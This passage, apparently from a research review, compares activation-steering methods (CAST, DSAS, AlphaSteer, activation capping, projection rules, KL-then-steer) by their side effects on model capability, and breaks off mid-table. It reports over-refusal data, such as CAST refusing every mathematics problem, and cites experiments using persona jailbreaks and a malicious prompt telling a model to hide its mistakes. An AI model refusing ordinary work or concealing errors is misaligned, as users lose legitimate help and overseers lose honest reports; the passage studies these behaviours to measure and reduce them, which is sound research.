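*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) examines whether an operator can predict which SAE features will cause fewer side effects. Duan tested 300 features in each of four models by adding each feature's direction at the last token of a passage. Duan measured stability (whether the feature changed the next-token scores in the same way across passages) and spread (how many features in a later layer also changed).

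Duan tried to predict both from four kinds of information available before steering:

- how closely the feature's direction resembles those of other features, which Duan calls crowding, and related measures of geometry
- how often and how strongly the feature is active
- which other features tend to be active at the same time
- how much the feature's direction would change the next-token scores if it went straight to the output

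The table gives rank correlations between prediction and measurement, leaving out how strongly a feature is active. The last column shows what improved when Duan used predictions to choose new features and tested them on new passages.

| Model | Stability | Number of later features changed | Improvement in the chosen features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | More stable, less spread |
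| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | More stable |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Slightly less spread |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Less spread |

In Llama, features predicted to be clean had about a quarter less spread, relative to their effect on the output, than those predicted to be messy. The selection tests were small, with 25 to 32 features in each group. The best single predictor also varied between models. In GPT-2, features with crowded directions changed a larger number of later features, as we would expect from entanglement, but in Llama the effect on next-token scores was a better predictor. An operator would therefore have to refit the predictions for each model and SAE.

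Duan didn't run capability benchmarks. A feature that disturbs few other features may still disturb one that the model needs for arithmetic. The main tests also applied steering at a single strength to a single token, so they don't show what happens when an operator clamps a refusal feature throughout a long answer.

### Which explanation fits the evidence?

The evidence favours entanglement as the explanation for changes in behaviour at moderate steering strengths. The important overlap seems to arise as the later layers process the added steering vector, which is why comparing the original vectors predicts so little about these changes.

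Entanglement can also explain why steering sometimes improves scores, which displacement alone should never do. O'Brien and colleagues found that a weak refusal clamp raised Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score, and Yang and colleagues also report gains from weak steering.

The severe loss of ability under strong steering seems to come more from displacement than from entanglement. Amplifying a philosophy feature did as much damage as amplifying refusal, and in Raj's tests the loss in predicting ordinary text closely tracked the size of the push. But entanglement could produce the same pattern, because the unwanted shift is strength times overlap and so also grows with the push. Ding and colleagues' comparison of ITI with CAA can't separate the two explanations, because ITI's much larger push increased both the displacement and the unwanted shift.

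Any constant push also steers inputs that don't need it. Herbster and colleagues, for example, link lower MMLU scores to honesty steering that pushed neutral text. This finding shows which inputs to leave unsteered, but either entanglement or displacement could still be causing the harm to those inputs.

Steering models with random vectors of the same length as the concept vector, at several strengths, and testing them on GSM8K would help separate the two explanations. Raj made such vectors but measured only their effect on the target behaviour. If random vectors lowered GSM8K scores only slightly, that would be strong evidence against displacement. If they lowered scores as much as the concept vector does, that would be weaker evidence for displacement, because ordinary activations vary more in some directions than in others, and a random vector may push them out of their usual range sooner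 than a concept vector of the same length.

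## Which ways of applying steering reduce the loss?

Plain steering pushes every input, although most inputs need no push. An operator can reduce the loss by steering fewer harmless inputs, or by doing less damage to the ones that do receive a push:

average loss on harmless inputs = f × L

The average loss across harmless inputs is f × L, where f is the share of those inputs that are steered and L is the average loss on the steered ones. Plain steering has f = 1. If steering lowers accuracy by 10 points and 5% of harmless inputs are steered, the average loss is half a point. But if that 5% is all mathematics problems, the entire loss falls on people who ask about mathematics.

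### Steering only when a condition is met

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee et al., 2024) introduced CAST, a method that uses a condition vector to detect harmful content and a separate refusal vector to change the model's behaviour.

1. The operator builds the condition vector c from pairs of safe and unsafe prompts.
2. While the model reads a new prompt, the program compares the activation h at one layer with c, using cosine similarity.
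3. If the similarity passes a threshold, the program adds the refusal vector as the model answers. Otherwise the model runs as usual.

The operator also has to choose the layer, the threshold, and whether harmful prompts should fall above or below it. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses CAST as a point of comparison, tries many combinations within the first 15 layers and keeps the one with the highest F1 score on its training prompts:

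F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and R is the share of harmful prompts that the condition flags. If a condition flags 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, its F1 is 0.95 on a test set with equal numbers of each. But if only one request in a thousand is harmful, the same condition flags 95 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones out of every 100,000, and its F1 is about 0.04. A high score on a balanced set is therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary users' requests will trigger steering.

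CAST does not weaken the steering when it is applied. In *PatchBench* (2026), for example, CAST uses the same refusal vector and the same strength as ordinary steering. If the condition wrongly triggers on a word problem, CAST will harm the model's performance as much as ordinary steering would.

CAST's condition can misfire on an entire subject. *AlphaSteer* reports that CAST failed every mathematics problem because the condition classified them as malicious. A test of over-refusal would not have revealed this, because with CAST, Llama 3.1 8B still answered 90.0% of the harmless XSTest questions (92.4% without steering) and Qwen2.5 7B answered 93.6% (97.2% without steering). When a refusal vector was added to every prompt instead, Llama answered only 4% of the XSTest questions but still solved 65% of the GSM8K problems.

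A word problem probably resembles neither the safe nor the unsafe prompts used to build a condition, so chance may largely determine which side of the threshold it falls on. CAST can preserve capability much better with other prompts and another target. When a different team used it to reduce toxic language in Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU accuracy was 74.3%, compared with 74.2% without steering.

Some methods change an activation by an amount that depends on the activation itself. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a version of angular steering that rotates an activation only if it already points partly along the target direction. Another method, SADI, selects the entries of an activation that differ most between contrasting examples, then amplifies each in proportion to its current value, so an entry close to zero on a harmless prompt stays close to zero.

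### Adjusting the push at each token

CAST makes one yes-or-no decision for a whole prompt. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, adjust the strength separately at every token. Their method, DSAS, works with any existing way of steering. If T(h) is the activation after ordinary steering, DSAS replaces h with

h′ = (1 − g) h + g T(h)

where g is a number between 0 and 1. When ordinary steering adds λv, this simplifies to h′ = h + gλv, so g acts as a volume control on the steering vector.

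A small classifier at each layer supplies g. To train it against toxic language, the researchers used 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral control sentences. They averaged the activations over each sentence, since nobody had labelled which individual words were toxic, and reduced each average to five numbers. The classifier estimates the probability that an activation comes from toxic text:

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ · h + b)))

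θ and b are the values learned in training. If the classifier gives a token a 2% chance of being toxic, the token receives 2% of the usual push. If the classifier can't separate the two kinds of text, g stays around 0.5 and every token receives about half the push.

The researchers measured how much toxic text three small models wrote, their perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, and their MMLU accuracy. For each method, they report results at the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3% of its original value. The table shows toxicity and MMLU accuracy, both in percent.

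| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B, toxicity | MMLU | Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B, toxicity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 60.8 | 18.5 | 53.1 | 29.4 | 74.2 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 60.0 | 4.5 | 51.8 | 14.2 | 73.1 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 59.8 | 3.5 | 51.8 | 9.8 | 73.0 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 59.1 | 14.1 | 53.1 | 11.1 | 74.3 |
| *AlphaSteer* | 11.4 | 60.0 | 6.9 | 52.9 | 16.3 | 72.7 |

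The MMLU scores are close together because every method had to stay within the same limits, so it is more useful to compare how much toxicity each method removed. In Qwen2.5 7B, adding DSAS to CAA lowered toxicity from 14.2% to 9.8% with almost the same MMLU score. An operator could instead use this improvement to steer more weakly and lose less capability. CAST's perfect MMLU score on Gemma is less impressive because toxicity fell by only about 4 points, so the condition may rarely have triggered.

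Wikipedia sentences and exam questions differ a good deal from the 32 control sentences, so they are a fair test of whether the classifier recognises unfamiliar harmless text, but a weaker test of written reasoning. The researchers also chose the steering strengths using the same measures they report, which makes all the results slightly optimistic.

In one example with a harmless target, the researchers steered a model away from bananas and gave it the start of a story about an old man in a forest. With plain CAA, the model continued with a remark about computer code. With DSAS, it continued the story, even at twice the nominal strength. But when the prompt was about a monkey that ate bananas, the model with DSAS avoided bananas by writing a garbled passage about computer files. Conditional steering protects the inputs it leaves alone, but the quality of the answers to other inputs still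 depends on how the model is steered.

### Leaving harmless inputs unmoved

*AlphaSteer* replaces the yes-or-no condition with a matrix, Δ, that computes the push from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

The researchers want Δh to be zero for harmless prompts and equal to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. They derive a suitable matrix as follows.

1. Record the activation at the last token of each of N harmless prompts. Put these activations side by side as the columns of a matrix H, which has d rows, one for each entry in the residual stream.
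2. Require ΔH = 0, so that none of the recorded harmless activations receives a push. This means that every row of Δ must be at right angles to every column of H. The set of all vectors that meet this requirement is the null space of H.
3. Find the null space from HHᵀ, which is only d by d however many prompts there are. The two matrices have the same null space, because if xᵀHHᵀ = 0, then multiplying by x gives |xᵀH|² = 0, and so xᵀH = 0.
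4. Split HHᵀ into its eigenvectors, the independent directions in which the harmless activations vary. Those with an eigenvalue of zero are directions that the harmless activations never use. Collect them as the columns of U and form P = UUᵀ.
5. Write Δ = MP, where M is any matrix. For a recorded harmless activation, Ph = 0, and so Δh = M(Ph) = 0 whatever M is.
6. Choose M so that MP turns the activations of harmful prompts into something close to r. This is a regression problem with an exact solution, plus a penalty that keeps the matrix from growing too large.

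Before the method learns anything about refusal, step 5 prevents steering from affecting harmless prompts, so the regression in step 6 can't undo this protection.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the harmless activations are (2, 1) and (4, 2). They lie on one line, and the null space is the line at right angles to it, in the direction (1, −2). The projection matrix is

P = [ 0.2  −0.4 ]
    [ −0.4  0.8 ]

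and P(2, 1) = (0.4 − 0.4, −0.8 + 0.8) = (0, 0). Now suppose a harmful prompt has the activation (3, −1) and the refusal vector is (0, 3). Ignoring the penalty, the matrix

Δ = [ 0     0 ]
    [ 0.6  −1.2 ]

does what is needed. It turns (3, −1) into (0, 1.8 + 1.2) = (0, 3), the full refusal vector, and it turns both harmless activations into (0, 0).

The guarantee covers only activations on the harmless line. If a new harmless prompt has the activation (2, 0), steering adds (0, 1.2) to it, which is 40% of the refusal vector. If the researchers had fitted the matrix on everyday questions and this prompt were a tax calculation, the guarantee would not cover it.

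Collecting more harmless prompts helps, but with enough varied prompts, the activations spread at least slightly in every direction. No eigenvalue is then exactly zero, and the only matrix that satisfies step 2 is one that never steers. The researchers therefore treat a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. A higher percentage leaves more directions available for the refusal push but moves harmless activations further, so in practice the push on harmless prompts is small but not zero.

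The researchers tested three models with seven kinds of attack on 100 harmful questions, and with four benchmarks of ordinary ability. The table gives percentages for two of the models. The AlpacaEval column compares each version's answers with the unsteered model's, so 50 means no loss.

| Model and method | Attacks blocked | Harmless XSTest questions answered | AlpacaEval | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
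| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 48.0 | 92.4 | 50.0 | 45 | 81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal vector on every prompt | 100.0 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 37 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CAST | 80.6 | 90.0 | 31.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, *AlphaSteer* | 91.9 | 91.2 | 48.1 | 46 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unsteered | 20.6 | 97.2 | 50.0 | 67 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, refusal vector on every prompt | 100.0 | 71.6 | 4.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CAST | 67.3 | 93.6 | 26.9 | 0 | 0 |
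| Qwen2.5 7B, *AlphaSteer* | 97.3 | 95.6 | 48.1 | 65 | 95 |

In Gemma 2 9B, *AlphaSteer* blocked 98% of attacks and left GSM8K accuracy at 79%. The mathematics results are stronger evidence of preserved capability than an unchanged MMLU score, because the models had to write out solutions. The scores are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 problems per test. Chance could therefore explain a change of a few points, but not the difference between 95% with *AlphaSteer* and 1% with the refusal vector applied to every prompt.

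The study also tested methods that refine the refusal vector but still add it to every prompt. One of these, Surgical, subtracts the part associated with refusing harmless requests. Llama kept its mathematics scores with Surgical but answered only 62.0% of the harmless XSTest questions. Qwen's GSM8K accuracy fell from 96% to 66%. Refining the vector reduced the loss, but much less reliably than using steering that is close to zero on harmless prompts.

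Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues later got weaker results from *AlphaSteer* when they used it against toxic language. In Qwen2.5 7B, it left toxicity at 16.3%, compared with 14.2% for plain CAA, and its MMLU score was slightly lower. It also reduced toxicity less than CAA in Gemma 2 2B, though more in the smallest Qwen model. MMLU fell by only 1.5 points in Qwen2.5 7B, but the comparison limited that loss by design, so the weakness appeared as a smaller reduction in toxicity for about the same MMLU loss.

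Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out that *AlphaSteer* is prone to overfitting when there are few examples, because it has to learn a very large matrix. Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584 entries in its residual stream, so the matrix has about 12.8 million entries per layer. The derivation suggests another problem with having few examples. If the only harmless examples were 32 control sentences, they would span at most 32 of the 3,584 directions, and a new harmless sentence would probably fall mostly outside them.

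Each of these two papers ranks its own method first, and teams usually tune their own method more carefully than a rival's. The targets also differed. *AlphaSteer* was built to refuse harmful prompts and did well at that, so the toxicity results don't overturn its refusal results. They do show that its protection of harmless inputs may not hold with a new target and a small dataset.

### Moving activations only as far as needed

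Activation capping is the name for the floor that *The Assistant Axis* sets along the "assistant" direction. If that direction is v, with length 1, and the floor is τ, the rule is

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5. An activation with a component of 8 along v doesn't change, because min(8 − 5, 0) = 0. Steering adds 0.2 to a component of 4.8 and 3 to a component of 2, which brings both up to the floor of 5.

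The researchers measured this component in 912,000 responses, some written in the model's normal role and others while it played characters such as a ghost or a pirate. They set the floor at the 25th percentile, which is close to the average for normal assistant responses. Many ordinary responses must therefore fall below the floor and be corrected. Capping seems to preserve ability on those responses mainly because the correction is small.

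Capping a single layer had too little effect, so the researchers capped eight of the 64 layers in Qwen3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the models on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to extract harmful answers, for example by asking the model to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%.

The capability tests used all of IFEval and EQ-Bench, 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions and 1,000 GSM8K problems. Capping applied to every token, including those in written solutions. The reported results show no loss of performance at the chosen settings, and slight gains on some benchmarks.

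Two features of the analysis make the result less certain. The researchers compared settings by adding up the changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another. They also chose the floor and layers partly by those same scores, as noted earlier. The questions used to set the floor itself were very different from the benchmarks' word problems, since they asked for the model's views on matters such as people who take credit for others' work.

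In the paper's capping tests, scores were consistently 2% to 3% worse with faster software than with the researchers' usual software. A change of software can therefore be mistaken for a capability loss of the size an evaluator is trying to rule out.

### Why one selective rule lost more than a fixed push

In April 2026, Herbster and colleagues compared three rules for applying the same steering direction. They used a malicious system prompt to tell Llama 3.3 70B to hide its mistakes or dismiss people in distress, then steered it back toward honesty or compassion.

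The rules depend on ρ = h · v, a token's position along the unit-length steering direction v. A classifier trained on good and bad responses sets a boundary, m, and tokens with ρ below m count as dishonest or dismissive.

| Rule | Push along v when ρ is below m | Push when ρ is above m |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed push | α × the average gap between good and bad responses | The same |
| Target projection | s − ρ, which moves the token to a set point s among or beyond the good responses | None |
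| Mirror projection | 2α(m − ρ), which reflects the token across the boundary if α = 1 and moves it further if α is larger | None |

An example with invented numbers shows how differently the rules treat a token just short of the boundary. Suppose m = 0, s = 5.6, the gap between good and bad responses is 4, and α = 4 for the fixed and mirror rules.

| Token | Position | Fixed push | Target projection | Mirror projection |
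|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly dishonest | −2.0 | 16 | 7.6 | 16 |
| Neutral, just below the boundary | −0.1 | 16 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Clearly honest | 2.0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The target rule moves the neutral token almost as far as the dishonest one, because the point it moves tokens to is well beyond the boundary. The mirror rule barely moves the neutral token. Activation capping behaves like the mirror rule here, because its push also shrinks to zero as a token approaches the threshold.

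The table shows results at the settings the researchers chose for each rule. A judge model scored honesty and compassion from 0 to 100. The unsteered model scored 82.2% on MMLU.

| Goal and rule | Score with the malicious prompt | Score after steering | Change in MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, fixed push | 24 | 75 | About −13 |
| Honesty, target projection | 24 | 77 | About −16 |
| Honesty, mirror projection | 24 | 62 | About −3 |
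| Compassion, fixed push | 25 | 78 | About −7 |
| Compassion, target projection | 25 | 75 | About −4 |
| Compassion, mirror projection | 25 | 71 | About 0 |

With a benign prompt instead of the malicious one, the unsteered model scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion.

Under honesty steering, target projection did more harm than pushing every token, even though it is meant to leave good tokens unchanged. According to Herbster and colleagues, this happens because activations from neutral text, such as exam questions and everyday instructions, fall below or near the honesty boundary in Llama. The target rule therefore classifies many of them as dishonest and moves them all the way to the set point.

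The classifier's training data helps explain this. It consisted of honest and dishonest accounts of the model's own past failures, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. An exam question belongs to neither group, so the classifier wasn't trained to handle one. DSAS addresses this problem by also training its classifier on neutral text. Herbster and colleagues didn't try that, but it seems the obvious fix.

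The problem didn't appear in Qwen3.6 27B, where target projection lowered MMLU by at most 0.6 points under honesty steering and 2.5 under compassion steering. Mirror projection also stayed within about 2.5 points. A rule that is safe in one model may not be safe in another, so an operator should check where neutral text falls before switching the rule on.

Mirror projection lost less on MMLU than the fixed push, but it also raised honesty less, by 38 points compared with 51. Part of its advantage may therefore come from weaker steering. But on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, mirror projection raised the honesty score from 53.6% to 75.5%, nearly as much as the fixed push, which raised it to 77.1%. Its selectivity thus seems to account for much of the difference in MMLU.

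Steering only the model's reply, and not the prompt, was a poor way to preserve its capability. The honesty score reached only 38 with the fixed steering rule and 42 with the other two. Steering apparently has to counter a malicious prompt while the model is processing it.

The researchers later tested the rules on toxic language, a target they had not used when developing them. All three restored most of Llama's normal politeness, raising its score from 20 under the malicious prompt to between 79 and 85. On AlpacaEval, mirror projection won 49% to 53% of comparisons with the unsteered model, depending on the strength, and target projection won 44% to 51%. The fixed push won 37% at the lowest strength and 6% at the strength used for the politeness score. The AlpacaEval runs steered a slightly later layer than the politeness tests.

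These tests used harmless prompts quite unlike those used to build the steering vectors, and the researchers chose their settings by trait scores and coherence, not by benchmark results. The evidence is cleaner in that respect than the evidence for capping. The tests cover exam questions and general conversation but don't test mathematics or programming separately.

In the Among Us experiment mentioned earlier, steering the impostors toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with target projection and to 80% with mirror projection. The paper attributes the change to honesty alone, arguing that neither rule measurably reduces capability. But target projection lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of the impostors' extra losses may have come from worse play, and the 80% from mirror projection is the safer estimate of honesty's effect.

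### Training the model to tolerate steering

Steering only under certain conditions reduces the number of harmless inputs that are steered. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) try to reduce the damage to the model's responses when harmless inputs are steered anyway. They start with a classifier that selects suspicious inputs for steering and sometimes selects harmless ones by mistake.

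KL-then-steer first trains the model on harmless inputs so that its predictions with the steering vector stay close to its predictions without it. Unlike preventative steering, it then keeps steering the trained model during use.

The training measures closeness with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of next-token probabilities. One form of it is

KL = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

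where p is the unsteered model's probability for token x and q is the steered model's. It is zero when the two agree exactly. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France. The unsteered model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "I", the start of a refusal, 0.1. If steering changes these to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. If training brings the steered probabilities back to 0.85 and 0.15, it falls to about 0.01, and the user will usually get the right answer even though the vector is still there.

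Stickland and colleagues report that training a model to respond normally to harmless inputs while it is being steered reduces side effects and keeps the benefits of steering. For this to work, the vector must have less effect on harmless inputs but still change the model's responses to harmful ones. Training only on harmless inputs doesn't guarantee this, because a model could meet the objective by becoming insensitive to the vector on all inputs. An evaluator therefore needs to measure refusals again after training and test kinds of harmless input that the training left out. A model trained on short factual questions, for example, might answer those correctly when steered but still make mistakes in a long calculation.

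The method also loses some of steering's advantages. Because it changes the weights, setting the steering strength to zero afterwards doesn't restore the original model. A developer who wants a new steering vector may have to train the model again.

### Use in deployed models

The studies of these methods all tested models in research settings, not in deployed products. *The Assistant Axis* notes that none of its models is a frontier model, and it turned off Qwen3 32B's reasoning mode. *AlphaSteer* says it did not test larger models or reasoning models. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and steering could affect each of them.

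Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Herbster and colleagues timed Llama 3.3 70B on one request at a time, and with each of the three rules the model ran within about 1% of its unsteered speed. They didn't measure speed with many simultaneous users, as a commercial service would have. In their tests, the best layer was about a third of the way through Llama and halfway through Qwen, so a developer would have to repeat the search for a layer, and the capability tests, with each new model.

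## Does steering cost more ability than a prompt or fine-tuning?

Steering usually reduces a model's ability more than a well-written prompt that changes behaviour by the same amount. Some newer steering methods can change behaviour more than a prompt does, but they have more side effects. The comparison with fine-tuning is less clear. Most of the evidence comes from small models and from concepts that have little to do with safety.

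### Comparing methods at the same target effect

A method may preserve ability only because it hardly changes the model. In comparisons by O'Brien et al. and Sprejer et al., prompts harmed ability less than feature steering but also changed behaviour less. A fair comparison would measure ability when both methods change the target behaviour by the same amount.

Suppose an operator tests two steering methods at three strengths each. The numbers are invented.

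| Increase in refusals of harmful requests | GSM8K loss with method A | GSM8K loss with method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| 20 points | 6 points | 3 points |
| 30 points | 12 points | 5 points |

Method B loses fewer points on GSM8K than method A at every level of refusal, but A looks less harmful if only their default strengths are compared. A's default adds 10 points of refusal and loses 2 points on GSM8K, while B's stronger default adds 30 and loses 5.

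A plot of side effects against target effect shows this. Each method has a curve, with one point for each strength, so the operator can compare the methods' side effects at the target effect they need. If two curves cross, the better method depends on how much change the operator wants. Bhandari and Wade matched effects this way when measuring the loss on word problems.

A prompt or a fine-tuned model usually has no adjustable strength, so it gives a single point. A steering method clearly beats that prompt or model if some point on the steering curve has both a larger target effect and smaller side effects.

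### The SteerScope comparison

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published the broadest comparison of this kind, using a test suite called SteerScope. They tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B: 19 that steer activations, two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning. The steering methods range from using the difference between two averages, as in CAA, to training an intervention for each concept.

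The models answered everyday instructions while steered toward one of 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly the concept appeared, from 0 to 2. This rating is one of SteerScope's 15 metrics. Three others measure how well steering carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the number and choice of training examples.

The remaining eleven metrics measure side effects. They are MMLU, MATH, SuperGLUE, IFEval, TruthfulQA, relevance to the instruction, fluency, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. Yang and colleagues combine them as

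combined side effect = (1/11) Σ (unsteered score − steered score) / range

The range is 2 for relevance and fluency and 1 for the rest. The subtraction is reversed for metrics where a lower score is better, so a positive result always means the score got worse. A value of 0.10 means the eleven scores got worse by an average of 10% of their ranges.

Steering can seriously damage a model even when the combined side effect is small. If it cut the model's MMLU accuracy from 58% to 25%, the level of guessing, and changed nothing else, the combined side effect would be only 0.33/11, or 0.03.

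No steering method had a larger target effect than the better prompt without also having larger combined side effects. Steering is therefore very unlikely to have a large advantage at equal target effect either. If a method had matched the prompt's effect with clearly smaller side effects, it would probably have beaten the prompt on both measures at a slightly higher strength. The researchers tested most methods at 14 strengths, so they are unlikely to have missed such a result.

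### What did A-PSR gain and lose?

A method called A-PSR had one of the largest target effects. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, designed it to imitate a prompt. They had noticed that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas most steering pushes every token equally. A-PSR instead sets the push separately for each token, at every layer:

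h′ = h + α × max(0, w · h + b) × z

Here z is the steering vector and α is the overall strength. Training sets z, w and b so that the steered activations resemble those of a prompted model. When w · h + b is below zero, the token is not steered.

In SteerScope, A-PSR raised the concept rating on the 2-point scale by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model. Its combined side effects were 0.11 and 0.12.

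The next table compares methods on English instructions for 50 of the concepts. It gives the gain in the concept rating and the loss in the relevance rating, each out of 2. A language model wrote the tailored prompt for each concept, while the fixed prompt uses the same wording every time. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added weights.

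| Method | Concept gain, 2B | Relevance loss, 2B | Concept gain, 9B | Relevance loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.45 | 0.51 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

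Prompts can have side effects too. The fixed prompt included an instruction to bring in the concept even if it made no sense, and the 9B model's answers became much less relevant. An operator who compares steering with a careless prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that steering harms ability less than prompting does.

In the 9B model, fine-tuning did no better than the best steering. A-PSR lost about as much relevance as LoRA but had a much larger target effect. In the 2B model, A-PSR had a larger effect and a larger loss than LoRA, so the table doesn't show which is better. The full fine-tuning results are less certain because they cover only 13 to 15 concepts. Each fine-tuned model was trained on a small set of examples about one concept, which is quite different from the safety training that developers give a chat model.

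In the 9B model, A-PSR had about three times the target effect of a simple difference of averages and about half the loss of relevance. Yang and colleagues also found across the suite that methods that train the intervention generally had fewer side effects for a given target effect than methods that compute a direction from activations. They suggest that training helps because it takes the model's output into account. Many of the safety studies described earlier used simple averages, so some of the losses they found may be avoidable.

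Training needs data, though. With 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, A-PSR's overall score fell behind the tailored prompt's in both models.

### Exams, mathematics and explicit rules

Yang and colleagues present their MMLU, MATH and IFEval results in graphs rather than a table. They note that some steering methods beat the tailored prompt on particular capabilities, though none beat it overall.

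The MMLU test uses single-pass scoring, so it may miss damage that builds up over a written answer. The models wrote MATH solutions of up to 1,024 tokens, but only for problems from the easiest of the benchmark's five levels.

Weak steering toward some concepts raised the 2B model's MMLU accuracy. The gain disappeared or became a loss when the researchers reversed the vector, so it depended on the vector's direction and not just on a small disturbance to the model. Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to entanglement between the concept and the tested ability. An operator can't count on such gains, because they depend on the concept and the benchmark.

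A method's ranking also depended on the side effect. Methods that did little damage elsewhere did not reliably cause fewer refusals of harmless requests.

### Larger losses in other languages

Yang and colleagues repeated part of the test with instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They compared each steered answer with an unsteered one in the same language, so a model's weaker Korean isn't counted as an effect of steering. The table shows the loss of relevance in Gemma 2 2B.

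| Method | English | Average of the other four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference of averages | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| *HyperSteer* | 0.34 | 0.72 |

*HyperSteer* (2025) trains a separate network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept. The target effect of most methods carried over well to the other languages. But of the 13 methods that had a clear effect in English, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more. An operator who checks steering only in English could therefore miss larger losses in relevance and fluency for people using other languages.

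### How far does the SteerScope result reach?

Equal weights are hard to justify for such different harms. They count a 10-point rise in compliance with harmful requests the same as a 10-point fall on SuperGLUE, though most operators would care far more about the first. Yang and colleagues therefore recalculated the results with a million random sets of weights.

| How the weights were drawn | Draws in which nothing beat the tailored prompt on both counts, 2B | The same, 9B |
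|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100% | 100% |
| Every set of weights equally likely | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Most of the weight on a few metrics | 88.6% | 92.1% |

The result clearly isn't due to the equal weights. But an operator who cares about only one or two of the side effects is more likely to find an alternative that beats the prompt. Reweighting also can't make up for tests the suite lacks, such as tests of programming or long conversations.

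The choice of layer is a more serious limitation. The researchers applied every single-layer method at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but 48% of the way through the 9B model. Some methods might have done better at another layer. Both models are also small, and larger ones might lose less ability when steered.

The choice of concepts matters most when applying this result to safety. Most of them are topics or features of text, and the tailored prompts included an instruction to mention the concept even when it seemed out of place. Forcing in a concept this way tends to make an answer less relevant, whatever the method. Steering toward refusal, by contrast, should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. SteerScope also omits CAST, AlphaSteer and the other methods designed to leave harmless inputs alone, which are the most likely to preserve ability.

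### Why do some steering methods beat prompting on AxBench?

Some steering methods do beat prompting on an older benchmark, which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built from the same kind of concept and used with the same two models. A judge gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2: C for the concept, I for relevance to the instruction and F for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

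overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any individual score is zero, the overall score is zero. For steering, the researchers tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best one using half of the instructions, and tested it on the other half.

In the original results, prompting averaged 0.89, three kinds of fine-tuning averaged 0.62 to 0.74, and the best steering method averaged 0.54. Steering with the difference of averages scored 0.24, and steering with SAE features scored 0.17. Raising the steering strength lowered the relevance score for every steering method.

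Later work narrowed the gap. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) brought SAE steering close to LoRA's score by using labelled examples to choose and name the features. *HyperSteer* performed nearly as well as prompting on concepts included in its training.

Two methods scored higher than prompting in both models. A-PSR scored 0.87 to prompting's 0.73 in the 2B model, and 1.12 to 1.08 in the 9B model. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested FLAS, which uses a trained network to move each activation in several small steps. On concepts it had not seen in training, FLAS scored 1.02 to prompting's 0.76 in the 2B model, and 1.11 to 1.09 in the 9B model. The 2B score has a margin of error of about ±0.05, so if the 9B score is similarly uncertain, its 0.02 lead there could be due to chance.

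AxBench and SteerScope reach different conclusions partly because the harmonic mean lets a higher concept score offset a lower relevance score. If one answer scores 1 for concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency, and another scores 2, 1 and 2, both get an overall score of 3/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. The overall score alone doesn't show that the second answer is less relevant.

 

A-PSR's separate scores show this trade.

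| Score out of 2 | Prompt, 2B | A-PSR, 2B | Prompt, 9B | A-PSR, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
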